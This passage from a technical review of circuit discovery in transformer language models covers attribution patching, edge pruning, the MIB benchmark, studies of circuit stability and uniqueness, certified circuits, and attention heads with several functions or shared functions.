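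The estimate can be poor. The ReLU neuron from the earlier example (a bias of −1 and two inputs of 0.6) has a gradient of 1, so EAP, like frozen routing, estimates the effect of removing one path as 0.6, when it is actually 0.2. Syed and colleagues found that EAP also overestimated effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, by a factor of about two, and that its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact ones. EAP fails completely if L is the KL divergence from the unaltered model, because that divergence is at its minimum before any patch, so every gradient is zero.

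Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several points between the altered and normal inputs. If both paths into the ReLU neuron rise together from 0 to 0.6, the neuron is active for only the last sixth of the way, so the average gradient is 1/6 and each path scores 0.1. The two scores add up to 0.2, the true effect of changing both paths, but each score understates the effect of changing its path alone. Averaging over five evenly spaced points, the last at the normal input, would give each path a score of 0.12.

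One version of this method, EAP-IG-inputs, interpolates between the two prompts' embeddings and typically takes five steps. Another, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations separately in each layer, which multiplies the amount of computation by the number of layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP both judge edges one at a time, though ACDC does so in a graph that has already lost other edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a trainable mask z between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

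Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j],

where y_j is component j's output on the normal prompt and ỹ_j its output on the altered one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the original model's while a penalty pushes more of them towards 0. At the end, the researchers round every mask to 0 or 1.

Each component now receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the software has to store those outputs separately instead of as a single running sum. This takes much more memory.

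Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect-object sentences from 30 templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | not run | – |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

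Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only edge pruning did better than guessing. Edge pruning's running time barely grows because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed.

Syed and colleagues had ranked EAP above ACDC overall, but they measured how well each method recovered the edges in circuits that people had found by hand. Those circuits may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. A method can therefore match them well without selecting edges that reproduce the model's output, or select such edges without matching them well.

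Edge pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The search used 32 high-end GPUs. The researchers examined only a small region of the circuit by hand, and they warn that a circuit can match the full model's output perfectly while misrepresenting how the model computes it.

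Researchers can still answer some questions from an edge list without fully interpreting the circuit. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applied a version of edge pruning to a GPT-2-style model that predicts interleaved time series. The circuits for two consecutive predictions shared no edges, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because separate searches can return different edges even for the same task.

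### Benchmarks and refinements

By 2025 there were enough methods that researchers needed a common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared them on indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a performance measure m, they defined faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(full model) − m(no edges)).

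Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can push f above 1. Whether this is good depends on the goal, so Mueller and colleagues used two scores. One rewards circuits for favouring the right answer as strongly as possible. The other, the circuit-model distance, measures how far f is from 1 in either direction, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A distance of 0 is perfect. Some of the results were:

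| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

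EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models, and the learned-mask method needed too much memory. Exact patching's poor result on Qwen may partly reflect the small number of examples the researchers could run. Exact patching also measures the effect of removing each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. Methods that selected whole components did worse than those that selected edges, because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges.

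A method can score well on this benchmark even if its smallest circuits are poor. The distance gives equal weight to every percentage point of edges kept, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges, which a person could most easily read, make up only about 1% of the range it covers. Faithful circuits also need not contain the right edges. Mueller and colleagues tested methods on a model they had trained to implement a known circuit. The best method, EAP-IG-activations, scored 0.81 at ranking true edges above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

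Later in 2025, a public competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods helped. Another team filtered out edges whose scores had unstable signs, positive on some examples and negative on others. The filtering matched or slightly improved on the best distances in several tests, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

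A third team returned to scoring whole paths from the embeddings to the logits, so two paths that shared an edge could receive different scores. Arad and colleagues report that the method's distance on indirect-object sentences was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, so the extra precision did not carry over reliably to a second model.

Ordinary edges also don't distinguish between token positions. The duplicate-token heads matter at the second "Bob", but an ordinary edge list includes their connections at every position. Giving each position its own edges creates a new problem, because the same role can fall at different positions in different sentences. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) handles this with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. In sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span despite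 their different lengths. The method can then average edge scores by role, provided the chosen spans suit the model's computation.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) still used attribution methods to look for the components and edges behind anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier influences a later estimate. The study first checked that its performance measure tracked anchoring, since a search can only find edges that affect the measure it uses.

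### A graph with 23 edges

In a small enough model, researchers can test every edge directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer with one attention block and one MLP block per layer. Its training sequences came from K Markov chains, each with ten states and a table giving the probability of each next state from the current one. The model receives a sequence with no label for the chain that produced it, and has to predict the next state.

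Counting only connections between blocks, the graph has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. The researchers then gave each attention block separate query and key inputs and split the second attention block's output into three parts, one for each source it draws on. This gives

2 + 2 + 6 + 6 + 7 = 23 edges,

which run into the first attention block's query and key, the first MLP block, the second attention block's query and key, the second MLP block, and the output. The split recovers some of the detail that edges usually lose. For example, an edge that carries the first MLP block's output through the second attention block to the second MLP block is really a two-step path.

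Gibson and colleagues replaced the value on each edge in turn with its average over 512 sequences and measured the change in the model's predictions. They kept the important edges, removed all the others together, and then tried adding or removing individual edges. Depending on K and the stage of training, they found four circuits:

- **Predicting from overall frequencies.** The first attention block averages over the sequence and the first MLP block turns the result into a prediction. The current state plays almost no part.
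- **Recognising a chain from overall frequencies.** The same average identifies one of the training chains, and the two MLP blocks combine it with the current state to retrieve that chain's probabilities.
- **Predicting from observed transitions.** An induction mechanism finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. This also works on unfamiliar chains.
- **Recognising a chain from its transitions.** The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention block averages these codes into a single vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP block uses that vector and the current state to make the prediction.

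In the textbook induction mechanism, the second attention block reads the embeddings and the first attention block's output directly. The edge list showed that here its query, key and value information came mainly through the first MLP block, which the attention patterns alone would not have revealed.

To check the last circuit, the researchers took the vector that identified chain B and patched it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted with chain B's probabilities. This result is evidence of what the edge carries, which the edge list alone could not provide.

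Even in this model, a short list of edges was not always enough. The transition-based recognition circuit worked well in a model trained on 32 chains but poorly in models trained on 64 or 128, and adding single edges helped only a little. Patching the vector still switched these models' predictions from one chain to another. Gibson and colleagues concluded that the models still averaged the codes into a vector that identified the chain, but relied on connections between blocks that the 32-chain model did not need.

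## Whether circuits are stable, unique and specific

Gibson and colleagues could test all 23 edges of their model directly. In larger models, researchers depend on automated searches, and a search will return a circuit whether or not the task has a single mechanism. How much the result explains depends on four questions:

- Consistency: do the same parts matter on different inputs for one task?
- Agreement: do different discovery methods select the same parts?
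- Uniqueness: is this the only small circuit that works?
- Specificity: does the circuit belong to this task, or would it turn up for any task?

Showing that a circuit is stable, unique or specific doesn't establish the other two properties. For example, if everything a model did depended on its first MLP block, that block would appear in the circuit for every input, so finding it there would not help explain any particular task.

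### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect-object sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP is similar to EAP-IG but computes its gradient under frozen routing. They applied both to components (heads and whole MLP blocks) and, separately, to individual MLP neurons.

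For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then measured three things:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set with the same size and mix of parts, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.
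- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

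The component circuits were consistent but barely specific. Removing the addition circuit, for instance, tended to damage answers to science questions about as much as removing the science circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

#### The role of shared MLP blocks

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. They make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. Seventeen components appeared in all six of that model's EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared blocks do general work, such as storing facts or putting tokens into a useful form, but they did not analyse what these blocks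 compute.

In the Gemma models, the circuits are so large that they almost have to overlap. A circuit for one addition prompt has about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 share at least 22. Reuse is high here mostly because MLP blocks score higher than heads.

Setting a whole MLP block to zero could damage any task, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiment using average outputs from altered prompts for the tested task instead of zeros. The specificity gaps for component circuits hardly changed, at 1.6 and 6.9 points. So the tasks must depend on how these blocks' outputs vary between prompts, and not only on a constant they supply.

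They also tested whether the components that two circuits did not share were specific to their own tasks. Only addition showed this clearly. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Addition and science questions could still use different algorithms, because a polysemantic block can do a different job in each task. Li and Subramani also compared sets of components, not edges, so the same blocks could be connected differently. But their result does undermine the common inference from shared components to a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 Medium reuses 78% of the heads in its indirect-object circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as evidence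 of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the same overlap would appear if every task needed those heads.

#### Why neuron circuits vary between prompts

Circuits can have low consistency even when the search isn't at fault. Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma-2-2B from learned features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network identifies. These circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On indirect-object sentences, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000.

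Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the answer vary from sentence to sentence. A circuit made up of recurring features can therefore leave out the features that select the answer.

#### Disagreement between methods

Li and Subramani found that component circuits varied more with the method used to find them than with the task. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks. If each circuit had 20 components, the circuits from two methods would share seven or eight, and those from two tasks would share about 14.

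### Several circuits for one task

Even a single method can find very different circuits that pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for such circuits. They trained masks on GPT-2 small's edges, much as in edge pruning, but replaced the activations on removed edges with zeros. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for choosing the same edges.

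Two circuits found on indirect-object sentences, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both favoured the correct name on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

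Other methods also gave unstable results. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested heads within a layer, its circuits shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. EAP's circuits changed when the researchers replaced the names in the sentences, although the task stayed the same.

Edge pruning was more stable when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary than when the search rewarded only the correct answer, since more circuits can meet the looser requirement. The overlap between its two least similar circuits was 0.34 under the stricter requirement and 0.064 under the looser one.

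Chen and colleagues explain this with an argument about sums. Suppose three edges add 3, 2 and 1 to the correct name's lead. The first edge alone gives the same lead as the other two together. Tens of thousands of edges have an enormous number of subsets, and many of these give nearly the same total. Small differences don't matter as long as the correct name stays ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap must exist under certain assumptions, one of which is that edge contributions approximately add.

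#### What the alternative circuits show about the model

Chen and colleagues argue that these are alternative mechanisms already active in the intact model, not backups that respond to damage, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit's edges, the model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges but chose the correct name only 46% of the time. The second circuit can do the task in isolation, but it doesn't preserve the model's performance when the other remaining edges are active.

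Their smallest circuit has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. It chose the correct name 86.7% of the time, even though L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the correct name's logit on these sentences.

The ablation may explain this reversal. With zeros sent to its query and key inputs, L10H7 cannot tell positions apart, so it should attend to all of them equally. "Bob" appears twice in the sentence and "Alice" once, so a head that suppresses whatever it attends to would suppress "Bob" more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use. But this would not explain why removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

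#### Whether any test could identify one circuit

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single it out from all the alternatives. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes how Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this by training MLPs small enough to check every candidate explanation on Boolean functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

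These were not transformers, so the result doesn't show how many explanations would fit a language model. But the searches were exhaustive, so a better search algorithm would not remove the ambiguity. Choosing between the explanations would require stricter criteria.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have no edges in common and still work the same way. Suppose heads A1 and A2 both find a repeated name, and heads B1 and B2 both use the result to suppress that name. The circuits A1 → B1 and A2 → B2 have different edges, but the same description fits both, so counting shared edges would exaggerate the difference between them.

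*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a sixth, ten distractors, and then the first five again, and the model must produce the sixth. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands in the training data or from a mixed sample, which made five conditions. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

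Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032. This could mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently, but circuits also varied a great deal between repeated runs within one band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did:

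- They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The additions improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In models larger than 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully common edges lacked.
- In those same models, replacing the internal state at the last position with the state from another band's prompt made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

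These results are good evidence that the circuits perform the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Using their procedure, they found that the two behaviours used different mechanisms.

The result doesn't show whether the indirect-object circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also share a mechanism. The copying circuits shared a substantial core, including most of the induction heads, and passed tests that exchanged their internal states. The indirect-object circuits shared almost no core, and their comparable accuracy doesn't show that their internal states are interchangeable.

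If different edges often serve the same role, a list of edges is only a sample of the possible implementations. An explanation should then describe the roles and which parts can fill them. In the copying study, running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

### How circuits change with the prompts

The prompts in the copying study had different tokens but the same structure. Changing the structure makes a larger difference. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. They then checked whether a circuit found on one variant was as faithful on a second variant as the circuit found on the second variant itself.

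Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In one task, a prompt listed which object was in which box and asked for the contents of a particular box. A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object listed, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

A failed transfer doesn't necessarily mean that two variants use separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure. A harder variant may also need everything that an easier one needs plus some extra edges, in which case the circuit would transfer only from the harder variant to the easier one. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms.

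Edge overlap again predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

#### One circuit for two mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine mechanisms that have little to do with each other. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

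| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit failed on the other's task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither. A researcher who saw only the high scores could easily mistake the mixed circuit for a single mechanism. The same could happen within one task if the model used different mechanisms for different prompts.

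Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. In all seven pairs of variants where transfer failed in both directions, this mostly placed the two variants in different groups. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random grouping showed some boundary between the variants in two of the seven. On the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so for now it is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for counting mechanisms.

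#### Circuits for a single prompt

If mixed datasets can hide differences, one response is to find a circuit for each prompt. Wu and Barez found in *Query Circuits* (2026) that this made the search less reliable. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from single indirect-object sentences recovered less than half of the model's performance on those sentences. A circuit based on scores averaged over many sentences recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset.

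A circuit found from one sentence sometimes worked on another sentence whose own circuit failed. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients and to scoring edges one at a time. To address it, they produce nine variants of a prompt, find a circuit from the original and from each variant, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's response to the original.

On exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the selected circuits scored about 0.6 out of 1 with 1.3% of the edges, while circuits found from the original question alone needed about 52%. This shows that a small circuit can reproduce much of the response, but the circuits were selected using the same score, so the match may be partly luck.

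Some evidence suggests that the edges in a circuit are not there purely by luck. In one indirect-object example with 500 edges per circuit, 66 edges appeared in every circuit that Wu and Barez compared, including the one for the whole dataset.

### How ablation and scoring affect faithfulness

A faithfulness score also depends on what values the excluded edges carry. In the copying study, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges found for only one condition, and measured the change in accuracy with three kinds of replacement values on the excluded edges. In Pythia-1.4b, adding these edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points when the excluded edges carried values from altered prompts, by 14 when they carried averages, and by 0.4 when they carried zeros. Zeros disrupted the larger models so badly that accuracy was near chance with or without the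 added edges.

Evaluations also differ in whether they keep only the edges that the search selected. Some keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points, so most of the apparent success came from edges outside the proposed circuit.

The measure of performance can change which method looks best. EAP-IG had the best average results in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which scored circuits by differences between logits. On the copying task, where the correct token had to rank first, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the measure may not explain the whole reversal.

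#### When the usual ratio breaks down

The usual faithfulness ratio works badly when its denominator, the full model's improvement over an altered prompt, is very small. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, performance is the probability of the correct answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scores −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the altered one, while the circuit scores 0.10:

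(0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 2.2

The circuit appears to recover more than twice the model's performance, although it favours the correct answer and the model does not. Wu and Barez instead use a score derived from the circuit-model distance:

1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − altered|, 1)

Here the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 gap between the model's two scores, so the circuit gets 0. The new score stays between 0 and 1, but it still compares only one number, so a circuit could match the model on that number and differ from it in everything else.

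### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against one kind of instability, which comes from small changes to the examples used in a search. Their method can be used with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this many times (they use 1,000) and record how often the algorithm selects each component or edge.
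4. Keep those that it selects in more than a chosen share τ of the runs. Leave out the rest, including any for which the runs disagree too much to support a decision.

The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone changes r examples, there is a probability of pʳ that step 1 deletes all of them, in which case the change has no effect. The share of runs that select an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that began above τ stays above one half as long as

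r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single added, removed or replaced example. With p = 0.99, it covers 59 such changes, but each run uses only about 1% of the data. The guarantee also has a small chance of error, 0.1% in these experiments, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues say their guarantee covers the final decision to include or exclude an edge, but their formula guarantees something slightly weaker, that most runs will still make the same choice. Suppose the algorithm selects an edge in 96% of runs, and someone adds an example that always makes the algorithm reject that edge. With p = 0.6, the share falls to about 58%. Most runs still select the edge, but the method would no longer include it because the share is below τ.

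The certified circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, those based on EAP-IG reached full accuracy on indirect-object sentences with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. For completing a range of years, they needed 1% instead of 4%.

A certified circuit may not be unique, because a different discovery algorithm or form of ablation could produce another one. It may not be specific to the task either, because the MLP blocks that recur in every task would easily pass a stability test. The method could also leave out something essential. If two heads are interchangeable and the algorithm selects each in half of the runs, neither reaches τ, even though the task needs one of them. Anani and colleagues caution that the guarantee applies only to a particular dataset and kind of change, and that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete explanation.

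Their results on image classifiers show why accuracy can be misleading here. On a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy and the full network reached 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the network's behaviour. The researchers also tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

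## Mismatches between components and functions

The edges in these circuits join whole attention heads and MLP blocks. To read an edge as a step in an algorithm, a researcher has to assume that the component at each end has one function and that no other component shares it. A circuit can pass tests of stability and faithfulness even when this assumption is false, because those tests measure how much an edge matters without identifying the information it carries.

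### One component with several functions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues encountered this problem with head 1.5 of their two-layer model. Besides performing induction, the head repeats earlier words where there is no pattern to continue, a behavior they call parroting.

One proposed explanation is that a single head can do both induction and parroting because attention scores add. For induction, the QK matrix gives a high score to a token if the text before it matches the current text. For parroting, it scores each earlier token by how often such tokens repeated in the training data. Softmax turns the combined scores into attention, and the same OV matrix copies whatever the head attends to.

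To separate induction from parroting (copying any earlier word), the researchers picked out one set of tokens where induction helps and another where parroting helps. Before they added paths for parroting, their induction explanation left 24% of the change in loss unexplained on the induction set (0.219 of 0.907) and 54% on the parroting set (0.777 of 1.444).

The edges into head 1.5 partly separate its two jobs, induction and parroting. Induction depends on what the previous-token head wrote at the attended position, while parroting needs only the token at that position. But both jobs use the edge from head 1.5 to the logits, so that edge's score on a set of prompts mixes the two in proportions that depend on the researcher's choice of prompts.

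Head 1.4 in a four-layer attention-only model has at least three jobs. Depending on the text, it attends to the last few tokens, acts as an induction head, or attends from one line's indentation to a deeper indentation on an earlier line. Researchers wrote prompts for each job, then forced the head to attend only to the beginning-of-text marker:

| Job | Correct top prediction, normal | Correct top prediction, altered |
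|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens | 100% | 80% |
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Indentation | 100% | 4% |

Someone who had used only the induction prompts would have found strong causal evidence that this was an induction head, but that label would have covered only part of what the head does. Most heads in GPT-2 small may be like this. One rough estimate, based on the ten most prominent learned features of each head, is that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles.

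#### Several jobs without superposition

Commercial models also contain heads that do several jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined an early head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to line width. The head attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model compute the length of the line. On ordinary text, it also attends between the tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the tokens of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs, and few of the examples the researchers looked at fell outside these clusters.

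An edge from a head with two unrelated functions can still be unambiguous to the components that read it. In GPT-2 small, a head's output can vary along 64 independent directions. A head could write information about years along one direction and about line width along another, and a later component could read only the first. A single neuron has only one output direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need input from other neurons to distinguish them.

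Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. It should be possible to split such a head into several heads that each perform one function and together reproduce the original. They have not done this for the line-width head, and they don't know whether it involves superposition. Either way, an ordinary circuit would show a single edge where there may be three separate connections.

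#### MLP blocks as opaque nodes

MLP blocks have the same problem on a much larger scale. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, yet most circuit analyses treat each block as a single node. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons, so one edge between two blocks stands for about 9.4 million (3,072 × 3,072) connections between neurons. Many of these neurons are also polysemantic.

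An edge from the MLP block in layer 3 to the one in layer 7 therefore shows only that something the first block writes affects something the second block computes. Two tasks could use entirely different neurons in both blocks and still share the edge, which helps explain why the same blocks appeared in the circuits for every task that Li and Subramani studied.

### One function across several components

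The earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" suggests why training might divide a function among heads. A head that attends from a preposition to "keep" can't raise the logit for "mind" only after "in" and for "bay" only after "at", because its OV matrix receives only "keep". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes how Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on sequences with many such conflicting patterns. When there were more patterns than heads, the models encoded each pattern in at least two heads. The researchers called this attention-head superposition, by analogy with the way a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

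They did not yet know what algorithm the heads used. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how just two heads can handle a large number of conflicting patterns. Applied to "keep", the method works like this:

- Head A attends from the preposition to itself. At "in" it adds 4 to the logit of "mind", and at "at" it adds 4 to the logit of "bay".
- Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the preposition and writes the opposite of whatever head A writes.

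After "keep … in", the logit of "mind" rises by 4. After "in" in any other text, it changes by 4 − 4 = 0. The two heads together make the prediction depend on both words, which neither head can do alone.

Different tests now point to different heads. On the text "keep … in", they give these results for the logit of "mind":

| Test | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 4 | 0 |
| Drop when the head's output is set to zero | 4 | 0 |
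| Drop when the head gets its output from a text with "in" but no "keep" | 0 | 4 |

The first two tests suggest that only head A matters, and the third suggests that only head B does. All three results are correct. The edge from head B to the output carries nothing on this text, but B is the only head whose behaviour depends on whether the text contains "keep".

Two heads can combine to produce the larger function, each doing a job that a person can state. In trained models, the division was less neat, with each head handling some of the patterns. Even so, once the researchers understood the algorithm, they were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right name for it.

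In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the heads' separate functions are harder to state. The model receives a sequence that contains two numbers from 1 to 4 and ends in 0, and must output an arbitrary answer it has learned for that pair. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats, and only two heads. Each head attends to whichever of the two numbers comes first in its own fixed ranking, which is 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the other.

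Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so the other number must be 1, 3 or 4, and the head raises the answers for 3 paired with each of those. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads.

The edge from each head to the output therefore carries a short list of candidate answers, and only the sum of the two heads' outputs identifies the correct one. The task didn't require two heads, since a single head could solve it if its internal vectors had at least four dimensions.

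#### Previous-token attention in a small language model

These constructions show that heads can share functions, but not that they do so in language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces learned so that only a few are needed on any one input.

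In an attention layer, these pieces can extend across heads. A piece of the query matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to the queries of all the heads in the layer, and a piece of the key matrix does the same for keys. The attention score in head h then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

score_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_i) (u_cʰ · R u_dʰ) (v_d · x_j)

Here c is a query piece and d is a key piece. Each v is the direction a piece reads, uʰ is what the piece writes in head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between positions i and j. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so a single pair of pieces can produce similar attention in several heads.

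The second layer contains a head, L1H1, that most researchers would call a previous-token head. It gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend there substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair, query piece 316 and key piece 329, which the model uses on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both pieces have their largest weights in L1H1 but also substantial weights in other heads. They interact most strongly at short distances.

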